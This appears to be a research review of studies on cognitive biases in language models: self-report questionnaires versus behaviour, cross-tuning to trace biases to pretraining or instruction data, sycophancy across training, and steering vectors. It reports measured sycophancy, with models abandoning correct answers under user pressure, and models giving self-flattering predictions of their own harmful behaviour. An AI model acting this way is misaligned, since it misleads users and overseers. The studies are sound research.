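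Kocielnik and colleagues wrote questions of this kind for the same four tasks and gave them to 11 models. A model rated how firmly it intended to stick to "a loss-averse strategy" through all 20 rounds of the card game, rather than rating "I see myself as someone who is talkative". Each task had two strategies, and the questions named one of them at a time. For sycophancy, the two strategies were independent judgement and deferring to the user when uncertain. The behaviour score measured how well the model's choices fitted the strategy in the questions. The prompts did not tell the models to act consistently with their answers.

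When the questions and the task were in one conversation, the average correlation between self-descriptions and behaviour was 0.40 across the three tasks other than the implicit bias word task, close to the human figure. The best Big Five correlations on the same tasks were 0.06 to 0.07, and none differed significantly from zero. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three showed significant correlations, two of them in the wrong direction.

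The comparison favours the specific questions because they mention the task and the strategy, and the Big Five items mention neither. Kocielnik and colleagues say they did this deliberately, to test specificity. But a model could then score well simply by continuing what the questions had just described.

### One conversation or two

To check for this, they ran the questions and the task in separate conversations with the same settings, so that the model couldn't see its earlier answers. The first two columns of the table give the correlation between self-report and behaviour. The last two show how well self-reports matched between the one-conversation and two-conversation versions, and how well behaviour did.

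| Task | One conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of self-report | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The link between self-described traits and behaviour largely persisted for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy. For implicit bias, it stayed strong but negative, so the stronger the models' stated intentions were, the less their answers matched them.

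The average correlation for honesty depends on a few models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of 0.86 to 0.97 in separate conversations, while seven others were at 0.15 or below. Across all four tasks together, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation, and Qwen3 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

Kocielnik and colleagues use the comparison to separate two reasons why a model's self-description might match its behaviour. One is that training has given the model a disposition that shapes both. The two should then still agree when the task moves to a new conversation, where the model's earlier answers are not in the context. The other is priming, in which the earlier questions and answers remain in the context and work like a weak instruction. Any agreement should then disappear in a new conversation.

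The priming effect is clearest for sycophancy. With no prior questions, the models gave in to the user on 55% of the dilemmas. That fell to 43% after questions about deferring and to 0% after questions about independent judgement. Safety testers who asked a model about its independence and then tested it in the same conversation would therefore find almost no sycophancy, even if the model gives in about half the time without those questions.

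The card task shows priming too. The models turned over 8.1 cards on average after questions about a loss-averse strategy, 18.9 after questions about a gain-seeking one, and 8.9 with no questions.

Even the Big Five questionnaire raised the number of cards to 13.2 and cut the giving-in rate to 17%. Whether a model calls itself talkative has no bearing on how many cards it should turn over, so this shift is closer to a cognitive bias than anything the card task was designed to measure. When researchers correlate traits with biases, giving the questionnaire first may therefore change the bias score.

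Persona prompts didn't create the missing links between self-reports and behaviour. When each model played 30 different characters, such as a retired businessman or a youth pastor, its self-reports became more stable between conversations. But the correlation for sycophancy in separate conversations rose only to 0.09, the correlation for honesty fell to 0.38, and none of the nine models without a positive link gained one.

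### Two strategies in one correlation

The correlations are hard to interpret because each one pools runs about two different strategies. Suppose a model rates its intention to judge independently at 6 and its intention to defer at 3. After the questions about judging independently, it never defers, so its behaviour fits that strategy 100% of the time. After the questions about deferring, it defers on 43% of the dilemmas, so its behaviour fits that strategy 43% of the time. The higher rating goes with the better fit, so pooling 27 runs of each kind produces a strong positive correlation. This would happen even if ratings and behaviour were unrelated among the runs about a single strategy.

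Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that their results for honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias form two separate clusters, one per strategy, and that only the card task shows a smooth trend. They also matched runs with the same settings and tested whether a larger difference between the two ratings went with a larger difference in behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.46 for the card task but was −0.02 for sycophancy. They consider this check unsuitable for honesty, where the two strategies, calibrated confidence and stable confidence, aren't opposites. The best evidence that specific questions predict behaviour therefore comes from the card task, which had the weakest headline result, and it applies only within one conversation.

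The same problem affects the case for a common cause. Kocielnik and colleagues see the negative correlation for implicit bias as a sign that safety training teaches models to state unbiased intentions but leaves their stereotypes in place. They compare the models to people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and end up showing more of it.

A simpler explanation is enough to account for the negative correlation. Suppose a model endorses unbiased categorisation more than fast, intuitive categorisation, but gives the same stereotyped answers whichever strategy the questions mention. The correlation is then negative because those answers fit the intuitive strategy better, and the model endorsed that strategy less. This doesn't show that models with stronger unbiased intentions are more stereotyped, and when the researchers compared the 11 models with one another, they found practically no relationship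 (a standardised slope of −0.03).

Separating the conversations rules out priming. But with only two strategies, a consistent self-description and consistent behaviour will almost always correlate strongly, positively or negatively, whether or not they share a cause. The remaining link for honesty could also be accidental, and Kocielnik and colleagues call it provisional. Using ten strategies per task instead of two would make such accidental correlations much less likely.

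### Comparing one model with another

The claim that biases vary with traits is mainly about differences between models, and Kocielnik and colleagues had too few models to test it well. With 11 models, a correlation must reach about 0.60 to be significant. Two of their eight Big Five comparisons were significant. Models that scored higher on neuroticism turned over fewer cards, as the researchers expected, but those that scored higher on openness gave more stereotyped answers, the opposite of what they expected.

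*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) provides a better test. Its questionnaire asks about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, rather than about human personality traits. The answers of 25 models formed five consistent traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary user requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same traits.

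The average correlation between models' self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40. For guardedness it was −0.14, although raters' scores were more reliable for that trait than for any other. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. Despite some measurement error, the ratings were reliable enough to show correlations of 0.55 or more. Replacing the Big Five with traits that suit language models therefore doesn't make self-reports agree with human ratings.

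Contreras also had language models rate the responses. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the models' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. Using a model as the judge could therefore make self-reports seem valid when human ratings would not support that conclusion.

A model may also be describing AI assistants in general when it appears to describe itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with 12 models and nine sets of behavioural tests. One set measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The models had to predict their own rates, and the researchers checked whether the models knew in which situations they behaved worse.

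The models' predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.04 when they saw only a description of the situation, and at 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. The correlation was 0.28 when the same prompt asked about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when the prediction was the average of what other models predicted about themselves. Models also made more flattering predictions when asked about themselves, predicting rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general.

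These results suggest another explanation for any link between self-description and behaviour that persists across conversations. A model may have learned from its training text what AI assistants are like, in which case its description will be correct to the extent that the model is typical. Such a description doesn't show how the model differs from others, which a trait measure must do. This could also explain why, in *AgentHabit* (2026), the self-reports of 14 models matched their most common behaviour on 50.9% of questions. Random choice would give 33.3%, but models could exceed that through either self-knowledge or a good guess about assistants in general.

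Blandfort and Pawar included the newer models Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose self-reports were no more accurate than those of smaller models (a difference of 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17). This is some reason to doubt that the better results for the largest models in *The Personality Illusion* were the start of a trend.

### Consequences for anchoring and framing

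None of these self-report studies measured anchoring or framing. They make it less likely that a questionnaire could identify the models most prone to anchoring, but they can't rule it out. The closest evidence comes from Takenami and colleagues, who found a near-zero correlation between assigned traits and anchoring in negotiations.

More specific questions would probably not predict behaviour much better. A researcher could ask a model to rate the statement "I intend to ignore irrelevant numbers when I allocate equipment" and then give it the test with the 74% anchor. In one conversation, the statement would work much like an awareness prompt, and the result would show the effect of the warning rather than of a disposition. In separate conversations, nearly every model would probably endorse the statement, just as they endorse unbiased categorisation, so there would be little variation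 in the ratings to correlate with behaviour.

Questionnaires are attractive mainly because they are cheap, but direct tests of behaviour are cheap too. Kocielnik and colleagues spent about $200 on model access for their whole experiment, including all four behavioural tasks. For a similar sum, a developer could measure anchoring directly on thousands of pairs of prompts.

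## Swapping training data to find where biases come from

A direct test shows how biased a finished model is, but not which stage of training caused the bias. The stage matters to a developer because repeating the instruction tuning of a small open model takes days, while changing its pretraining means starting over.

### The early case against instruction tuning

The first evidence pointed to instruction tuning as a source of bias. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) compared pretrained models from the GPT-3, T5 and Mistral families with tuned versions of the same models. Those models are long out of date, and the paper matters now mainly because it started the search for where biases come from.

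The study covered the decoy effect, the certainty effect and belief bias. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for a sure thing. In the plain version, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The other version multiplies both probabilities by four, so the choice is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. A consistent chooser picks the same amount both times, but many people switch to the $3,000 when it is certain. Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is plausible. For example, if all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, it doesn't follow that some diamonds are transparent, but the argument is easy to accept because the conclusion is true.

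The score is the share of target answers when the biasing element is present minus the share when it is absent. For belief bias, it measures how much more often a model judges an argument correctly when plausibility points to the right answer than when the argument is about invented things.

| Bias | GPT-3 DaVinci, base → tuned | T5, base → tuned | Mistral, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
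| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Decoy effect, cheaper product | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
| Decoy effect, dearer product | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |

Certainty and belief scores rose in every family, though the rise in T5's certainty score wasn't significant. The decoy results were mixed.

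The base models' low scores are hard to interpret. In the decoy test, the original DaVinci chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was, and a model that ignores the content of a question can't show much bias. The researchers also collected answers differently for the two kinds of model. The tuned models wrote their answers, while a base model's answer was whichever of a few set answers it gave the highest probability.

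One result suggests that the format hid an existing bias. When the researchers showed the base Mistral a few unrelated questions with answers, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, close to the tuned model's 0.29. The other base models' scores stayed low. *Instructed to Bias* left the origin of the biases open. Kraishan cites contrary work by Hagendorff and colleagues, who found that the intuitive errors of earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

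### Cross-tuning

Itzhak and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with an experiment based on a causal diagram. The diagram shows pretraining, instruction data and training randomness as possible causes of bias. It also separates latent bias, a tendency inside the model, from observed bias, which appears in the model's answers. Pretraining shapes the latent bias, and instruction data might shape either. The researchers assume that randomness affects only the observed bias, so averaging over several runs should reveal the latent bias.

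Their method, cross-tuning, swaps the instruction data of two models. OLMo-7B's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and Google had tuned T5-11B on Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks. The researchers tuned each model separately on each dataset, with three random seeds for each combination, which gave 12 models. If biases come from instruction data, they should be similar in models tuned on the same dataset, but if they come from pretraining, they should be similar in versions of the same pretrained model.

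They measured 32 biases, 30 of them from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. The clearest result was for belief bias on valid arguments. Each table cell gives the scores for the three seeds.

| Pretrained model | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 |
| T5-11B | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 |

All six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive ones, whichever data they were tuned on. Scores for the certainty effect tended in the same directions, but both models had some seeds above zero and some below.

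The researchers picked OLMo and T5 partly because their finished versions differed on these two biases, so the other 30 biases are a fairer test.

### Same data, different seed

Repeating the training with a new seed is the strict test of whether a bias profile is stable, and the results are mixed. The correlations below come from comparing the published scores for the 32 biases between pairs of seeds. For OLMo tuned on Tulu-2, they are 0.66, 0.56 and 0.43. For T5 tuned on Flan, one is 0.58, but the other two are about −0.14.

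The three T5 runs had learned equally much, each scoring 51% on MMLU, but they ended up with different biases. Their in-group bias scores were −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67, a range far too wide to be measurement error.

Itzhak and colleagues argue that averaging over the three seeds recovers a stable pattern. The average correlated with the developers' own tuned model at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. These correlations are respectable, but they leave 76% and 65% of the variation unexplained, respectively.

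The researchers also classed each bias as positive, negative or neutral and took a majority vote across the seeds, which matched the original model about 60% of the time. This is a modest result, because calling every bias neutral would have been right for 21 of the 32 biases in OLMo (66%), though for only 15 in T5.

A model's bias profile therefore depends partly on the particular training run, so testing a debiasing method on a single run can mislead. If a developer changed the data, retrained T5 once and saw in-group bias fall from 0.67 to −0.04, the random seed alone might explain the drop. Such a test needs several seeds with the new data and several with the old.

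### How the profiles group

To compare whole profiles, Itzhak and colleagues measured the distances between them and asked which way of grouping the models fits best. They used the silhouette score. For a single model it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the model's average distance to the others in its own group and b is its average distance to the models in the other group. The score of a grouping is the average over all models. It is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, about 0 when they overlap completely, and negative when models are closer to the other group than to their own.

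| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Grouping by pretrained model clearly fits best. Its score of 0.104 matches that of k-means, an algorithm that finds compact groups without using information about how the models were trained. But 0.104 is low. Models with different pretraining are on average only 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining. For instruction data, the difference is 4%.

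Correlations give a more familiar measure. Averaging the three seeds for each combination and comparing the 32 averages gives these figures:

| What the two sets of models share | Correlation between profiles |
|---|---|
| Pretraining (OLMo) | 0.49 |
| Pretraining (T5) | 0.33 |
| Instruction data (Tulu-2) | 0.37 |
| Instruction data (Flan) | 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.28 and 0.23 |

Models that shared pretraining had somewhat more similar bias profiles than models that shared nothing, but sharing instruction data made hardly any difference. With only 32 biases, each correlation between profiles could be off by about 0.3 in either direction, so the ranking is suggestive at best.

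The study's significance test is inconclusive. It compares each grouping with 100 random shuffles of the labels, and only the grouping by pretrained model is significant, not the one by instruction data. But the real groupings keep the three seeds of each combination together, while shuffling scatters them across both groups. Since runs of the same training tend to be alike, the test favors any grouping that keeps them together. The direct comparison between 0.104 and 0.028 doesn't have this problem.

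Instruction data mattered more when the researchers gave each model a separate score for each of the 200 scenarios per bias. The silhouette scores were then 0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for instruction data, both significant. Instruction data may therefore have more influence on which scenarios lead a model to show a bias than on its average level of each bias.

### What counts as pretraining here

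OLMo and T5 differ in more than their pretraining text. T5 has an older design with separate parts for reading and writing, has 11 billion parameters rather than 7 billion, and learned by filling in gaps in text instead of predicting what comes next. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the data, so it shows that biases depend on the model a developer starts with, but not that they come from the pretraining text.

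A replication with Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B partly addresses this, because the two models are similar in size and design. Itzhak and colleagues used six versions that other groups had already tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Grouping the versions by pretrained model gave a silhouette score of 0.096, compared with 0.014 for grouping by instruction data and −0.001 for grouping at random.

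Six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, though, so a grouping would match the pretrained models exactly by chance one time in ten. Also, one group of developers made all three Mistral versions and none of the Llama versions, so some of the apparent effect of pretraining could come from that group's training recipe.

The replication is more useful against a different objection, that the light tuning in the main experiment could make instruction data look less important than it is. To save money, the researchers used LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters alone and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their models recovered at least 85% of the original improvement on MMLU, but did not recover the biases as well. Google's fully tuned Flan-T5 scored 0.50 on belief bias for valid arguments, while the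 three cheaper versions scored about 0.10. The Llama and Mistral versions in the replication were fully tuned and still grouped by pretrained model, which is some reassurance.

All four pretrained models are small and date from 2024 or earlier (T5's design is from 2019). The main experiment stopped after instruction tuning, whereas current models also go through preference training and further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

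### Ordinary data and targeted training

Itzhak and colleagues conclude from these results that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases and that addressing them may require changes to pretraining. The first claim has some support, but the second doesn't follow from it.

Tulu-2 and Flan are meant to make models helpful and good at many tasks. Neither was designed to change how a model responds to anchors or frames, so swapping one for the other unsurprisingly leaves most of the bias profile in place. The experiment shows that ordinary instruction data barely changes the profile, but it didn't test whether training aimed at a specific bias could change it.

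The study's own figures show that instruction tuning can change a bias substantially. Before tuning, T5 and OLMo had nearly the same belief bias scores for valid arguments, −0.03 and 0.04. After their developers tuned them, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32, changes of 0.53 and 0.36. Pretraining may have determined the direction of each change, but it is odd to call a bias immovable when tuning changed it this much.

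Latent bias is a rather speculative idea. The researchers inferred it from how the tuned models grouped, and nobody observed it in the base models. A general difference in how the two architectures learn from examples could produce the same grouping.

### Stereotypes across 25 pretraining datasets

The obvious next experiment is to change only the pretraining text, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoided this expense by using models that other researchers had already trained and released, but it measured social stereotypes rather than cognitive biases. Its score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version, so 50% means no preference.

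In OLMo 2 1B, stereotypes appeared within roughly the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still acquiring basic language skills, and changed little afterwards. Post-training changed their strength modestly and in no consistent direction. Across ten seeds of a small Pythia model, the overall score varied by 3.9 percentage points, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4, so a steady average can hide large differences between seeds in individual categories, as it can with cognitive biases.

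Yahia and colleagues then compared 25 models that had the same architecture but different pretraining data. The profiles were broadly similar, and the changes followed no simple rule:

- Leaving out text from Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50%, but on race it raised the score on one benchmark and lowered it on the other.
- A mixture with 75% of one corpus and 25% of another scored 63.5%, higher than either corpus alone (61.9% and 61.0%).
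- Keeping only the top tenth of documents, as ranked by a quality filter, raised the score on one benchmark by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

They conclude that effective debiasing has to happen in pretraining. They have good evidence that stereotypes arise early, but none of the 25 datasets reliably removed them. Their measure could also miss some effects of post-training, since a model can learn to give users unbiased answers while still assigning a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence.

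### Following a user's hint

Work on misleading hints is closer to cognitive bias. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* tested models with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a user's guess or a fake earlier answer by the model. In four of five model families, the base model abandoned a correct answer less than 5% as often as the tuned model did. In OLMo-2, instruction tuning alone raised the rate from 5.3% to 57.7%. The July 2026 paper concluded that post-training largely shapes models' susceptibility to these hints and that developers should change their post-training recipes.

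*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), by three of the same researchers, revised this account in October. Four of its six base models could barely answer questions correctly in a chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon when given a hint. In plain text, the base models followed hints often, and tuning significantly lowered the rate in four of the six. Something similar had happened with Mistral's certainty effect in 2023.

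The researchers also trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no misleading hints. In chat format, it followed such hints at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. The small dataset seems to have taught the model to answer in a chat, where an existing tendency to follow hints could show, since so few unrelated examples could hardly have taught it a new bias.

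But post-training affects how strong the tendency is. Susceptibility to hints rose during the final reinforcement learning stage in 12 of 13 comparisons. Two models tuned from the same Llama base also differed. A wrong hint raised the probability of the wrong option by about 15 percentage points less in Meta's version than in the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3.

### Which questions a model gives way on

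*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) examines sycophancy in 741 saved versions of 30 models, taken from different points in training. The researchers give each model a short moral story, a verdict they wrote in the model's name, and a message from a user who disagrees with that verdict.

Most models already deferred to the user's opinion before post-training. The probability of deferring because of that opinion typically rose or fell by about 11 percentage points between the base model and the finished one. This fits the idea that the bias originates early in training.

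Two models with the same base model could differ in which stories they gave way on when the user disagreed. Hermes 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The user's disagreement raised the probability of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's model.

Huang and Cai measured how well earlier versions of a model predict which stories most easily sway the finished model, beyond what its behaviour without pressure already predicts. For Tülu 3 8B, predicting from its own version after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error. Predicting from a differently tuned model with the same base removed only 19%, and base models predicted little.

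These results are compatible with the cross-tuning results if pretraining influences how strong a bias is on average and post-training determines where it appears. The finer-grained silhouette scores are also consistent with this, since they showed a smaller gap between pretraining and instruction data. Sycophancy may develop differently from anchoring or framing, though, and nobody seems to have traced those two in this way. It makes sense for a company that uses a tuned model to test that model itself, because another model from the same base may fail on different questions.

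The studies also show that pretraining and instruction tuning are no longer clearly separate. In OLMo-3 7B, the effect of a user's disagreement rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, just as the developers added instruction data to a late phase of pretraining. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B followed hints more often than its tuned version, and its developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. A bias that appears before official post-training may therefore come from instruction data.

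### Proposals for pretraining

Itzhak and colleagues suggest three ways to intervene early. Developers could trace a bias to particular training examples and remove them, track bias scores during pretraining, or add a penalty for biased behaviour to the training objective. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally against waiting until after training to fix problems, and suggest rebalancing the data when an unwanted bias starts to emerge.

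T5 and OLMo both scored close to zero before tuning on the three biases for which Itzhak and colleagues report base scores, so a developer tracking bias through those scores would have seen nothing wrong. It would be better to put a copy of each saved model through a short round of ordinary instruction tuning and then test the copy. The 200-example experiment suggests that this could take little compute.

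Some evidence from outside research on cognitive bias suggests that the effects of changing pretraining data can last. *Alignment Pretraining (2026)* reports that adding positive text about AI to the training data improved models' later behaviour, and the improvement survived instruction tuning and preference training. Most of the benefit came from changes to the last 10% of base training, which takes far less compute than starting again. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining (2026)* proposes building the desired character into the data from the beginning. But *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining (2026)* describes the evidence on durability as mixed, and cites one study in which such effects tended to disappear when developers trained the model to reason.

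None of this work measured anchoring, framing or belief bias. Researchers could start with the 25 models that Yahia and colleagues used, which already exist and differ only in their pretraining data. They would tune each model in the same way with several seeds and compare the resulting biases. The models have only about a billion parameters, so many of their errors might reflect limited ability rather than bias, but the experiment would separate the effect of pretraining data from that of architecture.

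## Finding biases inside a model and subtracting them

Changing a model's pretraining is slow and expensive, so some researchers instead look for the internal activity that goes with a bias in a finished model and subtract it while the model runs. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four families of bias and reports 26 to 32% less bias, but subtracting random patterns of activity worked almost as well.

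### Four families of bias

Each family comes from an existing benchmark:

- **Judgement.** These are the 30 biases of Malberg and colleagues, including anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. An answer counts as biased if the biasing element moves it by more than one step on an 11-step scale.
- **Information processing.** The model compares two AI-written responses, shown in both orders. It is biased if it picks the same position both times. The items come from Koo, Lee and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*.
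- **Social.** The model answers questions about people in ambiguous situations, where the right answer is "Cannot be determined" but a stereotype suggests another.
- **Response.** The model answers opinion-poll questions, and the measure is how often it picks the first option.

The response family really tests response bias, and the information-processing items also test a preference for a position. Only the judgement family covers anchoring and framing.

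All three models tested (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B) chose the first poll option 77 to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. When the models compared two responses, their choice depended on the order of the responses in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama and 66% for Qwen.

### Warnings that help and warnings that backfire

Before looking inside the models, Huang and colleagues tried adding debiasing instructions to the prompts. The instructions reduced option-order effects in the response family, raising a measure of position independence by 40.5 points out of 100. They made little difference to information processing, and accuracy on the social questions rose by 5.9 points.

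The warning may not account for all of the 40.5 points, because in the printed example, the version with the warning also shuffles the options. If a model tends to answer that living standards will get better, and the fixed order puts "Get better" first, the model will seem to favour the first position. Shuffling will remove that apparent bias even without a warning.

On the judgement biases, accuracy fell by 4.4 points when the prompt told models to think carefully and consider only objective facts and expected outcomes. The average hides large differences:

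| Bias | Accuracy without instruction | Accuracy with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | 16.5% | 24.2% |
| Framing | 17.7% | 24.3% |
| Mental accounting | 33.4% | 16.8% |
| Disposition effect | 82.4% | 62.8% |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 42.8% | 21.8% |

Accuracy halved on hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later, but to switch to the larger one when both are further away. Huang and colleagues suggest that the instruction interferes with rules of thumb that work well for questions about time and money.

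The instruction may also have lowered accuracy without increasing the bias. An answer counts as accurate here if it matches the model's answer to the control version. If the control version didn't include the instruction, any instruction that changed the model's answers in general would lower accuracy. Still, the warning that Bini and colleagues tested backfired, which is another reason not to use a general warning as the default for judgement biases.

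### Reading a condition from a model's activity

A language model passes each token of its input through a series of layers (80 in both Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B). After each layer, a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, represents the token. Like a bias profile, this list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

A linear probe is a simple classifier. It multiplies each number in these lists by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, here the probability that the prompt belonged to the biased condition. Huang and colleagues used the activations at the last token. They fitted the weights on 80% of the prompts and tested the probe on the rest, where guessing would be right half the time.

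In the first design, the biased prompt contained only the biasing element, and the control prompt added a debiasing instruction. The probes were more than 99% accurate on average, but they had learned to detect the debiasing instruction, not the bias. They were almost as accurate in the earliest layers, where a model has barely begun to process meaning, and at layer 40 they were 100% accurate for all 30 judgement biases.

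The second design puts a paragraph of guidance in both prompts. For judgement biases, one version tells the model that earlier examples "often provide reliable indicators of future performance" and the other that they "do not reliably predict future performance". Both mention the same mental shortcut, but one encourages it and the other discourages it. Average probe accuracy stayed high:

| Family | First design | Contrastive design |
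|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 99.98% | 99.8% |
| Information processing | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| Social | 99.6% | 93.9% |
| Response | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the probes now detect genuine representations of bias. That seems too strong, because the two conditions still contain different sentences, and the same sentences appear in the test prompts. A probe can succeed by detecting which guidance the prompt contains, whether or not the model's answer is biased.

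Their own warning sign also remains, because the probes were still very accurate at the start of the network. If judgement accuracy averaged 99.8% over 80 layers, even the worst layer must have been above about 84%. A better test would drop the guidance and check whether the probe predicts which individual questions get a biased answer.

### Why transfer between models failed

Probes trained on Llama's activations and applied to Qwen's, or the reverse, were right 49.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that each model represents bias in its own way. The detailed transfer results come from the first design, in which the probes detected the instruction.

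The models would probably fail this test in either design. The thousandth number in Llama's activations has no particular relation to the thousandth in Qwen's, since each model develops its own arrangement during training. Two models could represent anchoring in the same way and still fail, just as two maps of one city would disagree if one were rotated. For the same reason, the average similarity of 0.01 between the two models' bias directions is little evidence of whether they represent biases alike. A fair comparison would first require learning how to translate one model's activations into the other's.

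### Subtracting a direction

To build a steering vector, Huang and colleagues average the activations in each condition and take the difference:

v = (1/N) × Σ hᵢ(bias) − (1/N) × Σ hᵢ(control)

Here N is the number of prompt pairs and h is the list of activations at one layer. They scale v to a length of 1, then subtract a multiple of it at every token while the model answers:

h′ = h − αv

The number α sets the strength of the subtraction. Suppose there are only two activations, averaging (3, 1) in the biased condition and (1, 1) in the control. The difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling. With α = 1.5, later activations of (2.5, 4) become (1, 4), so the subtraction changes only the activation that differed between the conditions.

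They tried 31 strengths from 0 to 3 at three layers per model, with 100 test questions per family. Their bias score is the share of answers classed as biased, so it can't be negative, unlike the score of Malberg and colleagues. The share fell by 26 to 32% at the best settings. Judgement and information-processing biases needed strengths of 2.6 to 3.0, while social and response biases needed 1.6 to 1.7 in Llama and only 0.3 to 0.4 in Qwen.

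Steering worked best in the first 15 or so layers, although the probes were often most accurate around layer 40. A layer where two conditions are easy to tell apart is therefore not necessarily a good place to intervene. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) similarly found that, across 50 behaviours, the distance between positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked.

### The cost in capability

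The abstract pairs the 26 to 32% reduction with negligible damage to Llama on 25 standard benchmarks. But the two results come from different settings. For the benchmarks, Huang and colleagues chose strengths that preserved at least half of the model's accuracy on simple questions, and these were mostly much weaker:

| Family | Llama: α | Llama: bias reduction | Llama: benchmark change | Qwen: α | Qwen: bias reduction | Qwen: benchmark change |
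|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 0.1 | 6.2% | +0.1 | 2.2 | 13.5% | −19.0 |
| Information processing | 0.1 | 4.7% | +0.3 | 1.8 | 12.8% | −10.8 |
| Social | 0.1 | 8.7% | −0.9 | 0.1 | 14.3% | −0.3 |
| Response | 0.1 | 7.1% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 15.1% | −1.1 |

Llama lost less than one point on average, but its bias fell by only 5 to 9%. Qwen lost an average of 19 points with judgement steering, including about 50 on a test of medical knowledge. No benchmark result covers the settings that gave the headline reduction.

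The averages may also understate the damage. Unsteered Llama scored 0.5% on Winogrande and 3% on PIQA, where guessing between two options would give about 50%. Scores this low suggest a problem with the answer format, and steering could hardly lower them further.

An earlier, coarser search shows how misleading a low bias score can be. Strengths of 3 to 8 eliminated measured bias completely in every family. In the same search, accuracy on ten questions such as "What is the capital of France?" had already dropped to zero at a strength of 1. A model too damaged to name Paris can still count as unbiased if it gives the same useless answer to both versions of a question. (Qwen kept 60% accuracy at 2.2 in the later search, so strengths in the two searches may not be comparable.)

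### Random directions work almost as well

If a steering vector reduces bias because it represents bias, a random vector of the same length should reduce bias much less. Huang and colleagues tested 100 random vectors at a strength of 1.5, using 50 questions per family. The table shows by how many percentage points the share of biased answers fell.

| Family | Llama: learned | Llama: random | Qwen: learned | Qwen: random |
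|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 12.1 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Information processing | 11.6 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| Social | 11.8 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Response | 13.0 | 14.5 | 12.0 | 12.2 |

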